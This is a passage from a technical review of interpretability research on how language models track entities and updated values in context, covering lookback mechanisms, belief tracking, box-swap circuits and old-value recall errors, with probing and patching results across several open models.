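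In Gemma 2 2B, a tenfold increase in length changed little. With more filler, the lexical signal lost influence, and the positional signal became more diffuse, though it accounted for a slightly larger share of the answers. At 10,000 tokens of filler, almost no positional information remained for the first half of the list, except for the first group. The paper suggests that the weaker lexical signal and noisier positional signal may together cause poor recall from the middle.

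The suggestion is plausible for long lists of similar records, such as a table of customers and their orders. If a blurred position is the cause, wrong answers should come from records near the correct one. They should come from anywhere in the list if competing records only diluted attention and all matched the query equally well.

The evidence for long texts in general is weak. The padding test covers one small model on one task, and it measures which signal the model follows when signals are made to conflict, not how often it recalls a fact. The damage also doesn't match the lost-in-the-middle effect, because it begins at the second group and covers the whole first half of the list, while recall in that effect is good near the beginning.

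In another experiment in the same paper, the number of pairs mattered more than the number of tokens. The team padded lists of 3 to 19 groups to the length of a 20-group list, and the signals behaved much as they had without padding. A long report in which only one sentence resembles the question has few pairs to confuse, so poor recall from its middle probably has some other cause.

### Lookbacks

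The reflexive signal is an example of a more general pattern that Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) call a lookback in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*. The model copies one piece of reference information to two places. One copy, the address, goes to an earlier token that also holds the payload, the information a question might later ask for. The other copy, the pointer, goes to a later token. An attention head at the later token forms its query from the pointer and its keys from the addresses, and where they match, it copies the payload to the later token. Without lookbacks, the model would have to carry every detail of a story forward, because it processes the story before it reaches the question.

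The study used short stories in which two characters each fill a container. In one, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and the question is what Carla believes the cup contains. Llama-3-70B-Instruct answers with two lookbacks in a row. In the first, "Carla" and "cup" in the question each lead to a pointer that means "second". Together, these pointers match the address at "coffee" and retrieve a payload containing only the drink's place in the order, "second drink". The second lookback uses that place to fetch the word "coffee".

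Patching separated the two stages. In the donor story, Carla acts first and fills the cup with tea. When the researchers copied the stream at the answer position from this story into the original in layers 34 to 52, the model answered "beer", which is wrong for both stories. The copied state evidently encoded "first drink", which is beer in the original story. From layer 56 on, the same patch produced "tea". The model therefore replaces the drink's position in the order with the word itself between layers 52 and 56.

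Prakash and colleagues used only stories that the model had answered correctly, so their account describes successful lookups. Each story also had just two pairs, so every pair was at one end of the list, where Gur-Arieh and colleagues found the positional signal reliable. The two studies therefore agree.

A further lookback appears when the story adds a sentence such as "Bob can observe Carla's actions", which gives Bob a belief about her cup. Patching that sentence alone changed the answer only in layers 10 to 23, and patching the question and answer tokens alone changed it only after layer 31. In the layers between, neither patch worked alone, but patching both places together did. A lookback would produce this gap, because a patch in one place replaces only the address or only the pointer, so the two no longer match. The evidence for what the payload contains in this case is still preliminary.

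### Belief and reality

A character's belief can differ from reality, and the model then has to keep two values for one object. In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) gave models texts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." A capable model completes "Anna thinks the cup is" with "blue" and "In fact the cup is" with "red". According to the preprint, both colours use the same value slot, and a separate mechanism at the query selects which one the model outputs.

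The evidence for selection at the query is fairly direct. The researchers searched the residual stream at the query's last token for a few directions that determine whether the model reports the belief or the fact. They then copied those directions from a text about a different object in a different colour. Copying from a belief text made the model switch from the cup's real colour to the colour Anna believed it to be, and copying from a reality text did the reverse. This happened in every case in models from the Qwen, Mistral and OLMo families. The models did not name the other text's colour, as they would have if the copy had contained a colour. Removing the belief directions from an otherwise normal run reduced OLMo-2-7B's accuracy on belief questions from 96 percent to zero.

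The shared slot is a set of directions that control which colour the model names, rather than a single place that contains both colours, since "blue" and "red" are different tokens at different positions. Directions found with belief questions had 87 to 95 percent as much effect on reality questions, and the reverse was also true. But the paper's methods section describes this swap at the answer token, while its results refer to the value token. If the swap happens where the model is about to name a colour, shared directions are less surprising, because both kinds of question are answered with a colour word.

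Information about belief and reality is also present at the colour words, where a linear probe in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct could perfectly tell the believed colour from the real one. Steele and colleagues therefore claim only that the directions they found don't make this distinction. They used a small set of sentence templates and did not test queries and keys. In a summary of the work, they add that they have not traced either part to particular heads. The mechanism at the query may be the pointer of a lookback, but nobody has shown this yet.

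### When two boxes swap their contents

An instruction to move things makes an earlier statement out of date, whereas beliefs and facts can stand side by side in a text. In *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, Oh and Demberg (2026) used short texts about three boxes. In one, a rabbit starts in Box R, a sock in Box S and a toy in Box T. An instruction then swaps the contents of R and S, and the model must say what is in Box R.

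Because of the causal mask, the model can't go back and change what it has stored at "rabbit" or "sock". It could build a complete new record of all three boxes at the swap sentence. Or it could leave the old pairs as they are and redirect the lookup when the question arrives. If the boxes have binding IDs 0, 1 and 2, redirection after a swap of boxes $i$ and $j$ means replacing the ID in the question according to a rule $\rho$ that exchanges these two IDs and leaves every other ID $m$ alone:

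$$\rho(i) = j, \qquad \rho(j) = i, \qquad \rho(m) = m$$

Box R has ID 0, which becomes 1, and the object with ID 1 in the original list is the sock.

The patching results favoured redirection. A patch at the end of the swap sentence affected only the answer about one box, while a patch at the answer position had a stronger effect and affected the answers about all three. Information about the sock moved directly from the word "sock" to the answer position, without first passing through an updated representation of Box R.

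In Gemma 2 9B, 38 of the 672 heads were enough for 89 percent accuracy when the outputs of the other heads no longer depended on the text. The whole model scored 100 percent, and random sets of 38 heads scored 34 percent, about chance with three objects. Some of the 38 heads carry information about the boxes through the swap sentence. Others move the resulting ID to the answer position, and the rest use it to read the object.

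Oh and Demberg tested which heads determine the address by copying only attention weights from a text in which the answer was at a different place in the list. Doing this for the heads that bring the ID to the answer position raised the logit of "rabbit" by 6.79. Box R contained the rabbit before the swap, so redirecting a few heads pushes the model towards an old-value error.

The researchers also changed the binding IDs in these heads' queries and keys. Shifting the query from one ID to another changed which ID a head attended to most in 47 percent of cases, and shifting the keys did so in 31 percent. Shifting both should cancel out because the query and keys match again, and it changed the most-attended ID in only 12 percent of cases, compared with 6 percent for a random shift. When the researchers shifted only the keys at the box labels, attention moved in 42 percent of cases but the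 answer's logit hardly changed. Shifting the keys at the objects changed both attention and the logit.

This matching is much less clear in other models. In Gemma 3 12B, shifting the query changed the most-attended ID in 4 percent of cases, compared with 8 percent for a random shift. In two Llama models, shifting the keys worked but shifting the query did not, and the two shifts did not cancel out when combined. The models may therefore all redirect the lookup, but with heads that do it differently. Nearly all the tests used a single swap, and a longer series of changes could require a different mechanism.

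### Does a model keep a running record?

*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies longer series. Each text lists the contents of seven boxes, gives several instructions to put, remove or move objects, and ends with an unfinished sentence such as "Box 1 contains the". If the model updated a full record as it read, its state at the last token should reveal where every object is.

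CodeLlama-13B assembled the contents of the queried box and little about the others. Linear probes trained to predict the box of any object mentioned in the text were right less than 30 percent of the time, where chance was about 12 percent. Probes trained to predict only whether an object was in the queried box reached almost 90 percent, where chance was 50. The researchers also could not decode updated contents at the instructions themselves. A linear probe can miss information stored in a more complicated form, but the patching results for swapped boxes support the same conclusion.

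The model might still apply the instructions one after another at the last token, in successive layers. If so, the layer where the queried box's earlier contents are easiest to decode should come before the layer where its final contents are easiest to decode. Tang and colleagues found no such order and concluded that the model gathers the relevant statements in parallel.

The model finds an object that an instruction has added to a box by passing positional information in the same directions of the residual stream as it does for the original contents. Removing an object is harder because the original statement remains in the text and still matches the query. The model marks the object at its token in the removal instruction, which makes the object a less likely answer. The mark doesn't depend on the box, so removing a jar from one box also made "jar" a relatively less likely answer for other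 boxes.

Probes could detect an object's removal at the object's name and, more accurately, at the box number. Erasing this information at the box number didn't change the answer, but erasing it at the object's name brought the object back into the answer. The model used the information at the name, which didn't specify the box, even though the more precise information was decodable at the box number.

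In the standard test this shortcut is invisible, because each object occurs only once. Tang and colleagues therefore wrote 300 texts for each of three situations in which it should fail, and counted how often the model wrongly left out the object:

| Situation | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3. Remove the hat from Box 0. What is in Box 3? | 84% | 49% |
| Boxes 0 and 3 each contain a pill. Remove the pill from Box 0. What is in Box 3? | 56% | 27% |
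| Remove the peach from Box 1, then put it in Box 0. What is in Box 0? | 62% | 1% |

The instruction about the hat is odd because Box 0 contains no hat, and a human reader might also suspect a mistake. The example with two pills gives no reason to suspect one, but both models still often dropped the wrong pill.

Erasing the mark restored the missing object in 66 percent of CodeLlama's failures with the hat and 73 percent with the pills, but only 24 percent with the peach. To get the peach right, the model also has to determine that the "put" instruction came after the "remove" instruction, and erasing a mark does not help with that.

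## Wrong answers after a value has been updated

The order of statements also matters in conversations when someone changes their mind. Suppose a user asks an assistant to plan gluten-free meals and later switches to Mediterranean ones. Both requests stay in the context, but only the later one is valid.

If the assistant then gives "gluten-free" as the current preference, it makes an old-value error, returning a replaced value of the right variable. Guo and colleagues call this stale binding. A head that matched on meals but not on their order could cause it. If the assistant instead answers "jazz", which the user named as a favourite kind of music, it has confused two variables. Guo and colleagues count this error separately, and a head that matched on any kind of preference could cause it.

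### Forty-six keys with up to 400 values each

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, adapted a test of proactive interference from research on human memory. Proactive interference occurs when something a person learned earlier gets in the way of recalling something newer. In the test, a model reads a stream of pairs such as "visual art: Pollock" and "tools: plunger". The stream has 46 keys, each the name of a category, and each key receives between 3 and 400 values. The keys appear in random order, but the same key never appears twice in a row. At the end, the model has to give the latest value of every key, and its accuracy is the share it gets right.

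Accuracy fell in all the models, which ranged from 600 million to more than 600 billion parameters. The decline was roughly linear in the logarithm of the number of updates, so accuracy fell by about as many points from 10 to 20 updates as from 100 to 200. Mid-sized models started with perfect scores, and all but one dropped to zero at 400 updates per key. The largest models still scored relatively high at that point.

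The errors also changed as updates accumulated. With few updates, most wrong answers were values that the key had held shortly before its final value. With more updates, most were much older values. With the most updates, the models increasingly gave values that the key had never had, and many of the other errors were values from the first few updates.

To test whether the length of the text caused the decline, the researchers gave all 46 keys the same number of updates, either 125 or 350, and varied only how many keys the model had to report. Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta, was almost always right about two keys, but its accuracy was below 5 percent when it had to report all 46. The text was equally long and each key had equally many old values in both cases, so neither length nor competition between a key's old values can explain the difference. Part of the decline in the main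 test must therefore come from asking for 46 values at once.

Telling the models to forget all earlier updates to a key improved accuracy by less than ten points at 100 updates. The errors then clustered around values just before the instruction, as if the instruction had drawn attention to them. It worked better to insert a staged exchange in which a simulated user asked for the current values and a simulated assistant replied with made-up ones, then present the remaining updates as a new task. With this exchange, Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well at 150 updates as it normally did at 30 to 45.

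### The same text with and without overwrites

In the simplest test by Guo and colleagues, the question is about only one variable. Each prompt has 20, 40 or 80 lines. Several lines assign numbers to that variable, and the rest are unrelated. In the control prompts, the earlier assignments go to variables with different names of the same length. All the numbers stay in the same places, but the variable in the question has only one value.

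Qwen2.5-7B was nearly perfect on the controls. With overwrites, its accuracy depended on both the number of old values and the length of the prompt:

| Old values | 20 lines | 40 lines | 80 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 91% | 85% | 70% |
| 8 | 51% | 45% | 38% |

Longer prompts therefore greatly reduced accuracy only when they contained old values. Of the model's 333 wrong answers, 331 were old values of the right variable, and the other two were numbers from elsewhere in the prompt.

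Larger models start to fail at higher numbers of old values. With 64 old values in 320 lines, Qwen2.5-72B gave an old value in 11 of 50 prompts and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, in 7 of 50. Neither made any other kind of error. In a separate test with 256 old values, GPT-4o gave an old value in 32 of 36 dialogues, even when it could write a sentence of reasoning first. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which reason at length before they answer, got all 36 right. Strong reasoning models therefore no longer have serious trouble with simple overwriting of a single variable.

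To study richer material, the team built Controlled In-Context Memory (CICM), a benchmark of conversations, planning tasks and agent logs. A program determines every value and the correct answer, so the researchers can label each wrong answer as an old value, another variable's value or something else.

One part requires models to make decisions, such as booking a venue, caterer and shuttle after the requirements have changed several times. Four reasoning models each chose the best option in 88 to 95 of 96 cases. The remaining cases were invalid or incomplete responses and technical failures, and none was a readable decision based on outdated requirements.

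### Logs of 2,048 operations

Reasoning models did much worse on CICM's long logs from a warehouse or a software-release system. Sixteen slots each hold one item, and each operation rotates the items among two, three or four slots. Only completed operations in the production system count, so the model must ignore aborted ones and those in a test system. After 2,048 operations, it must say which item is in a particular slot.

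GPT-5.6 Sol, a reasoning model from OpenAI, answered 9 of 40 questions correctly. Claude Opus 4.8, from Anthropic, answered 18 correctly but left nine responses unfinished because they reached the output limit of 128,000 tokens. When the researchers instead gave the models a snapshot of the final slot contents, both answered all 40 correctly.

This test measures more than whether the model chooses the current value over an old one. In the meal example, the model only has to select the current preference, which is stated in the text. But the log never states the final contents of a slot, so the model has to work them out by following an item through hundreds of moves, and one mistake can make the answer wrong. In one case, Opus 4.8 traced the 210 most recent moves correctly and then went to the wrong slot at operation 514.

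All 13 wrong answers that Opus 4.8 completed named an item that had been in the slot before. This is weak evidence that old values caused the errors, because there were only 16 items and each moved hundreds of times, so nearly every item will have been in nearly every slot.

The snapshots are also much shorter than the logs, but length alone is probably not why Sol fails. In four pilot cases, Sol failed on every full log but answered correctly when the researchers marked all the operations as cancelled and kept the length the same. It also answered correctly when they deleted only the operations that did not affect the answer. This suggests that Sol can follow the necessary moves when it doesn't have to pick them out. Four cases are too few to settle this, and the team ran out of service credit before finishing a larger follow-up.

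Another set of logs contained pending operations that took effect only when a later line confirmed them. Opus 4.8 answered 12 of 17 questions correctly, compared with 16 of 17 when each operation's effect appeared on the line where it happened. With so few questions, this difference could be due to chance.

Guo and colleagues say that their results do not estimate how often deployed agents fail. They constructed the logs, and the models had no tools, while a real agent might be able to run a short program to track the items. Old values also made up a smaller share of the errors on two benchmarks that other researchers built, with 25.9 percent in a test of tracking what is in different boxes and only 1.4 percent on BABILong.

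### When the old value comes up again

The main part of CICM has 1,200 conversations about meals, music and learning styles. In half of them, the user mentions an old value again near the end, saying they are still thinking about it when comparing options. Qwen2.5-7B gave an old value in 84.8 percent of the conversations with this late mention and in 14.5 percent of those without it.

A human reader could reasonably take such a remark as a change of mind, so the researchers replaced it with a statement that the value was an earlier choice and no longer current. Qwen's rate of old-value errors fell to 25.5 percent, not far above the 17.0 percent with neutral text in the same place, and GPT-4o's fell from 19.0 percent to zero. Most of the original effect therefore came from the ambiguous wording.

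Placement still mattered for Qwen. A further test used 600 pairs of conversations. The two conversations in each pair contained the same messages, including one saying that the old value no longer applied. The question included an instruction not to treat later mentions of earlier choices as updates. The message about the old value came 20 to 32 messages before the question in one version and 2 to 8 messages before it in the other. Moving it closer raised Qwen's old-value rate from 14.8 to 36.7 percent. GPT-4o gave no old values in either version.

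The effect was smaller in a more varied set of conversations, where Qwen's rate rose from 21.7 to 27.8 percent and Llama 3.1-8B's did not rise. A late reminder that a value is obsolete can therefore backfire, but not in every model.

### How multiple choice hides the error

A test can miss old-value errors if it records only whether an answer is right or if it offers a list of answers. Guo and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B on 783 questions about changed preferences, taken from the existing benchmark ICF-Bench, once with free answers and once as multiple choice. Accuracy was almost the same, at 69.3 and 70.9 percent, but old values made up 82.1 percent of the wrong free answers and only 29.4 percent of the wrong multiple-choice answers.

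The options changed which wrong answers the model gave without making it much more accurate. GPT-4o classified many of the free answers, so the 82.1 percent figure is somewhat uncertain. Even if 20 of its labels were wrong, the share would be at least 73.8 percent.

### Do recent or early values come back?

Guo and colleagues find that when a model returns an old value, it is usually a recent one. In the simple overwrite test with two old values, all of Qwen2.5-7B's old-value errors gave the more recent of the two. With four old values, 81 percent gave the most recent one, and with eight, 44 percent did. Choosing at random among the old values would give the most recent one 50, 25 and 12.5 percent of the time. With 64 old values, three larger models made 34 old-value errors, 18 of which gave the most recent old value. No model returned the first value in any of these tests.

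Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, report the opposite tendency. They tested 39 models on streams with 46 keys, much like those of Wang and Sun. Each key received 3 to 300 values, and the models had to give either the first value or the latest one. As the number of values per key increased, accuracy on the latest value fell from 94 percent to 3 percent, while accuracy on the first value fell from 94 percent to 25 percent.

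The causal mask may explain part of this advantage. When a model processes the first value of a key, it can detect that no other value came before, but it can't determine whether a value is the last because another update may follow. Even if the first value is easy to recall on request, it may not be the one the model wrongly gives when asked for the latest.

Of 9,753 wrong answers to questions about a key's latest value, pooled from 54 models, 56.1 percent gave an earlier value of the same key and 42.5 percent gave no value. When each key had three values, the wrong values had a mean position of 0.12 on a scale from 0 (the start) to 1 (the end). With more updates, the mean moved towards the middle.

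The three studies compare as follows:

| | Guo and colleagues, overwrite test | Wang and Sun | Chattaraj and Raj |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variables with repeated updates | 1 | 46 | 46 |
| Type of value | numbers | words | words |
| Wrong values with few updates | mostly the most recent old one | shortly before the latest | near the start |
| Wrong values with many updates | still often recent | far back, many from the first few | closer to the middle |

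The number of keys could explain some of the disagreement. GPT-5 answered all 36 questions correctly when Guo and colleagues gave it 256 old values of one variable. In the 46-key test, it scored 99 out of a possible 188 on the latest values, combined over all loads. Chattaraj and Raj also found that with 200 or more values per key, a session tended to end with either more than 85 percent of the answers right or fewer than 5 percent. If the model looked up each key separately, more sessions would probably fall in between. In the low-scoring sessions, something that affects the whole answer probably breaks down, so the errors may reveal little about how a model chooses between two values of one variable.

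But the number of keys can't explain why Wang and Sun disagree with Chattaraj and Raj, because both studies used 46. With few updates, Wang and Sun found errors close to the latest value, while Chattaraj and Raj found them close to the start.

Pooling may be part of the reason. Most models made few errors at three values per key, so many of the wrong answers probably came from weak models such as Llama 3.2 1B, which got only 1 of 188 latest values right. The streams also differed. Chattaraj and Raj put the first values of all 46 keys together at the beginning, which may have made those values stand out.

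Their position figures are also hard to interpret. If the three values of a key have positions 0, 0.5 and 1, a mean of 0.12 implies that about three quarters of the intrusions were the first value, yet the paper reports 14 percent. Both figures could be correct if the 14 percent refers to all loads together, but the text does not make this clear. Chattaraj and Raj suggest that attention generally favours the start of a text, but acknowledge that they have not tested this explanation.

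To settle the disagreement, researchers would need to give the same models the same streams and ask about one key in some runs and all 46 in others. They would also need to vary whether the first values come in a block. For each model and load, they could count how often the model returns each old value and compare those counts with the counts expected from random choice. The mean position of the returned values is not enough, because a mean near the middle could come from random errors or from a mixture of very early and very recent values.

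### Failures without an update

Models can also fail when no value in the context has been updated, as in the lost-in-the-middle effect. In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) placed a school maths problem either at the end or in the middle of a long text. In a text of 64,000 tokens, Xiaomi's MiMo-v2-Flash solved 96 percent of the problems at the end but 8 percent of those in the middle.

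The text around the problem consisted of other maths problems with worked solutions. When the researchers used news and Wikipedia articles instead, MiMo-v2-Flash did slightly better with the problem in the middle than at the end. With the worked solutions, 98 percent of its wrong answers in the middle matched the answer to one of the surrounding problems. The model's drop from 96 to 8 percent therefore depends on competing material as well as position.

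Qwen2.5-7B gives better evidence that position alone has an effect. Among unrelated articles, its accuracy was about 30 points lower in the middle than at the end, at both 32,000 and 64,000 tokens. At 8,000 tokens the difference was only 4 points, which could be chance. Three other models showed almost no difference with unrelated articles at any of these lengths.

Zhang and colleagues also tested four newer models. When the surrounding problems had worked solutions and the text was 64,000 tokens long, three of the models did about equally well in both places, while MiMo-V2.5-Pro lost 32 points in the middle. Without the solutions, all four lost between 16 and 56 points, depending on the model and the length of the text. The researchers note that these losses may come from confusion with similar questions rather than from position itself.

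The 331 old-value errors also came from Qwen2.5-7B. Position alone can't explain them, because the model was nearly perfect on control prompts with the current value in the same place. Those prompts had at most 80 lines, far below the lengths at which its accuracy dropped among unrelated articles. Both problems could occur together in a 32,000-token conversation with an updated preference in the middle, but none of these experiments tested this.

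## Attention to old and current values inside the model

When a model answers "visual" although the user has switched to "reading", its attention heads may have read mostly from the old statement, or they may have read the new one and a later step overrode it. Which of these happened can't be determined from the answer alone. Guo and colleagues investigated this in open models, where researchers can record and change the internal states. Most of their evidence comes from Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1-8B and Pythia-160M, and none of the three was used in every test.

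### The current value is still decodable

The team first trained a linear probe on CICM's 1,200 conversations about music, meals and learning styles. Each topic has seven possible values, so the probe chooses among 21. It takes the final layer's residual stream $h$ at the answer position and computes a probability for each value $v$:

$$P(v \mid h) = \text{softmax}(Wh + b)_v$$

Training determines $W$ and $b$. The researchers trained the probe five times, each time leaving out a different fifth of the conversations, and scored each conversation with the probe trained without it. The probe ranked the current value first in 91.2 percent of the conversations for Qwen and 89.7 percent for Llama.

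When the models wrongly answered with an old value, the probe still gave the current value a mean probability of 84.8 percent in Qwen and 82.2 percent in Llama. Probes trained on shuffled labels gave it 3.2 to 6.4 percent, which is about chance for 21 values.

The probe can't reach these figures just by detecting which values the conversation mentions, because it mentions old values too. If "visual" and "reading" left equally strong traces and nothing marked the later one, a probe could do no better than 50 percent in a conversation with one old value. So the stream at the answer position must contain something that correlates with being current. This may be the order of the updates, or it may be a less useful cue. In half of the conversations an old value comes up again near the end, so a probe could learn that a value mentioned twice is probably out of date.

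The current value was slightly harder to decode when the model failed. After adjusting for conversation length, the probability of decoding it was 7.5 points lower on old-value errors than on correct answers in Qwen, and 7.3 points lower in Llama. Most of the information was still there, but the probe learns its own way to read the residual stream, different from the matrix the model uses to compute its logits.

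The researchers therefore tested whether the probe's directions could change the answer. They subtracted the probe's weights for the competing value from its weights for the current value, then added the result to the stream at the answer position. At the highest strength, the added vector was 40 percent as long as the stream. Adding it in the final layer made the model repeat its original kind of error less often. The error rate fell by 39.5 percentage points more than with a random vector of the same length in Qwen, and by 69.5 points more in Llama. Adding the vector near the middle of the network had almost no effect.

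So the answer can still change at the very end of the computation. The experiment doesn't show where the mistake began, because the researchers knew the correct answer when they chose the direction, and a push in the last layer can directly make a word more likely.

### How much attention goes to old values

To measure where the heads read, Guo and colleagues add up a head's attention weights on all old statements of the variable, $A_{\text{old}}$, and its weight on the current one, $A_{\text{current}}$. The old-value share is

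$$\rho_{\text{old}} = \frac{A_{\text{old}}}{A_{\text{old}} + A_{\text{current}}}$$

Suppose a head at the answer position gives the old value, "gluten-free", a weight of 0.06, the current value, "Mediterranean", 0.02, and everything else, including the attention sink, a total of 0.92. The old-value share is 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.02), or 75 percent. The share leaves out the sink, which would otherwise make both weights look negligible.

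In Qwen, after adjusting for length, the share averaged over all heads was 19.4 percentage points higher (95 percent interval 17.9 to 21.0) in the 589 conversations with old-value errors than in the 471 with correct answers. The difference was largest in late layers. Guo and colleagues call this preference for old values "attention drift".

In Llama, the same comparison gave a difference of 1.2 points, with an interval from −0.5 to 2.8, so there may be no difference. Llama made old-value errors too, and its probe results were close to Qwen's. Its errors could come from a few heads whose shift is lost in the average, or from steps after attention.

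Some of the difference in Qwen may also reflect which conversations it failed on. Qwen's accuracy fell from 47.1 to 31.7 percent as the number of old values rose from one to six, so its failures include more conversations with many old values. Even a head that gave every statement of the variable the same weight would have a higher old-value share in those conversations, rising from 50 percent with one old value to 86 percent with six. The adjustment for length removes only part of this effect, to the extent that conversations with more updates are also longer. But Llama was given the same conversations, and if its errors also fell mainly on those with many old values, this effect alone should have produced a clear difference in Llama as well.

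### Updates shift attention even when the answer is right

A separate experiment paired each conversation containing a conflicting update with another of exactly the same token length in which the value did not change. In all five models with reliable controls (Pythia-160M, Pythia-1.4B, Qwen-1.5B, Qwen-7B and Llama-8B), the update shifted attention and query-key matching towards the old value. All 20 comparisons, made at several stages after the update, showed a shift in this direction.

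Four of these models almost never gave an old value in this experiment. Llama-8B did so in 2 of 72 trials, and Pythia-1.4B in 1 of 144. The shift therefore also occurs when the model answers correctly.

One experiment tests whether an update raises the model's old-value share, and the other tests whether the share is higher when the model answers wrongly. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the share is 20 percent without an update, 45 percent with an update and a correct answer, and 46 percent with an update and a wrong answer. The update raises the share by about 25 points, but the share hardly differs between correct and wrong answers. Someone could use it to detect an update but not to predict an error. Llama's results look roughly like this, but in Qwen the share was also higher when the model answered wrongly.

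Guo and colleagues use "attention drift" for both findings, so a claim that drift occurs in five models means only that updates shift attention in those models. They acknowledge that this common shift alone does not explain the larger models' rare errors.

Choosing the latest of several values is also a different task from copying a single value. The team ran Qwen2.5-7B on 200 prompts in which the variable had only one value, and ranked its heads by a simplified version of the copying score from the needle tests. They also ranked the heads by how much attention each gave the latest of several assignments. Of the eight heads that most favoured the latest assignment, only two were among the sixteen best copying heads. Across all heads, the rank correlation between the two scores was −0.02. A list of retrieval heads from a needle test would be a poor guide to the heads that determine whether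 the model uses an old value or a new one.

### Replacing states and keys in Qwen

Attention could differ between successes and failures without causing either. To test whether it is a cause, Guo and colleagues took 120 overwrite prompts on which Qwen2.5-7B gave an old value and built, for each, a partner prompt that the model answered correctly. The partner assigns the earlier values to other variables, as in the control prompts of the overwrite test. For example, if a failing prompt assigns 41, then 17, then 63 to the same variable, its partner assigns only 63 to that variable.

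The researchers then copied one internal state at a time from the successful run into the failing run. They measured the gap $g$ between the current value's score and the old value's score in the output, and computed how much of the difference between the runs each replacement recovered:

$$R = 100 \cdot \frac{g_{\text{replaced}} - g_{\text{failed}}}{g_{\text{successful}} - g_{\text{failed}}}$$

If the gap between the two values is equally large in both runs but in opposite directions, a 50 percent recovery only makes the values tie, so even a large recovery may not correct the answer.

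| State copied from the successful run | Mean recovery |
|---|---|
| Residual stream, early and middle layers | −0.5% |
| Residual stream, late layers | 78.1% |
| Keys of the old assignments | 49.2% |
| Key of the current assignment | −21.3% |
| Keys of all assignments | 11.1% |
| Query at the final position | 11.2% |
| Output of attention heads (approximated) | 36.0% |
| Output of late feed-forward layers | 13.2% |

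The high recovery from the late residual stream is expected, because a state near the end of the computation already contains most of the finished choice. The result mainly helps show when the choice is made. The early and middle states recovered nothing, so Qwen selects a value in its late layers.

In the successful run, the old lines (those with 41 and 17) name other variables, so their keys match the question less well. Copying only these keys, without changing the value vectors at those lines, closed about half the gap. Qwen's error therefore depends largely on how well the old lines match the query.

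Copying the current assignment's key made the error worse. Guo and colleagues do not explain this, but the key in the failing run may contain a sign that this line replaces an earlier one. In the successful run, the same line replaces nothing, so its key would lack that sign. The effects also do not add up. The recoveries for old and current keys sum to about 28 percent, but copying all the keys together recovered 11 percent.

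The replacements show that old lines compete for attention because they name the right variable, but they don't explain why Qwen fails to reject those lines as outdated. The successful prompts contain no update, so the copied keys come from a text in which the model didn't need to compare dates or order.

### Single heads in Pythia-160M

To identify individual heads, the researchers used Pythia-160M, which has only 144. They gave it 648 prompts, each containing a few solved examples and four old values. The model answered 466 correctly and gave an old value for 142. As they had with Qwen, the researchers paired failing runs with successful ones. They ranked the heads on 43 pairs and tested the ranking on 53 others.

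Replacing the outputs of just 12 heads had 81 percent of the effect of replacing all 144. Head 10 in layer 8 alone accounted for 36 percent and head 2 in the same layer for 19 percent. Guo and colleagues then measured separately where these two heads read and what they passed on:

| Head in layer 8 | Measurement for the current value | Correct answers | Old-value errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head 10 | Lead in attention score over the strongest old value | 1.70 | −0.26 |
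| | Attention weight | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| | Push of its value vector towards its own token | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Head 2 | Lead in attention score over the strongest old value | 1.86 | −6.31 |
| | Attention weight | 0.57 | 0.08 |
| | Push of its value vector towards its own token | 0.20 | 0.18 |

The push towards the right token is nearly the same in successes and failures, so the heads would have passed on the right value if they had given the current line enough weight. They failed at choosing where to read, the first of the two places where a model can fail to produce the right answer.

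The two heads failed to very different degrees. One had a lead of −0.26, which is almost a tie, with the strongest old value getting about 1.3 times the current value's weight. Head 2 clearly gave more weight to an old value. In both heads, a single old value outscored the current one on average, so they would tend to give an old value more weight even if the other old values were absent.

Removing the heads that most promoted old values corrected 38.4 percent of 73 old-value errors that had not been used to choose the heads. Removing random sets of the same size from the same layers corrected 8.7 percent on average, though the 95 percent range across random sets reached 29.9 percent. The selected heads thus contribute to the errors, but most errors persisted without them. Removing the heads that promoted the current value turned 4 percent of correct answers into old-value errors, about the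 same as the 3 percent for random heads, perhaps because other heads took over their function.

Head 2's preference for the old lines depended more on its keys than on its query, and the keys depend on what earlier layers wrote into the residual stream. Eleven heads and one feed-forward layer, all between layers 3 and 7, supplied most of the relevant input. Replacing their contributions to the key recovered 86 percent of the difference in attention score and 75 percent of the difference in the answer's score. Doing the same with random components from the same layers recovered 4 and 6 percent.

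The 75 percent is surprisingly high, since replacing the head's entire output had accounted for only 19 percent. The two percentages may use different baselines, or the replaced inputs may have also reached other heads. The comparison with random components still supports the claim that these inputs matter to the match. Guo and colleagues caution that they have not established whether the components encode the order of the assignments.

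### A repair that later turns undo

The choice between two values can also change as a conversation continues. To track this change, the researchers cut conversations off at several points, such as right after the update or after some unrelated text. They added the same question at each point and ran the model again.

In Pythia-160M, replacing the update's key with the one from a matching conversation that the model had answered correctly fixed 92.8 percent of the test failures when the question immediately followed the update. It fixed only 8.7 percent when the question came after the remaining turns, which included a later mention of the old value. Replacing the query instead of the key fixed 77 percent in the first case and 6 percent in the second.

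Because of the causal mask, later turns could not change the repaired key, so it was still in place when the question arrived. But the later mention of the old value had added another key, and the question now came from a different state and a greater distance. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of these three changes. The later mention is a likely cause, since such mentions also made old-value errors more frequent in Qwen.

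In 82 of 121 failing conversations, Pythia-160M favoured the current value right after the update and switched to the old value only after more text. In the other 39, it favoured the old value right after the update.

The current value also became harder to decode. The probe's mean probability for it fell from 0.81 right after the update to 0.35 at the final question, while probes with shuffled labels reached at most about 0.22. So this small model lost some of the information about the current value, in addition to old values outweighing it. The decline was much smaller in Qwen and Llama.

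Pythia-160M gave old values in 129 of the 144 trials in this experiment. The larger models made too few errors for the same analysis, so researchers don't yet know whether their wrong answers also form after the update.

### Two statements under rotary encoding

A head could prefer an old statement to a newer one even if both matched the question equally well in content. Guo and colleagues show how this follows from rotary position encoding, which rotates pairs of entries in queries and keys by an angle proportional to position.

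Let the current and the old statement have the same key before rotation. A statement that lies $t$ tokens before the question then has the score

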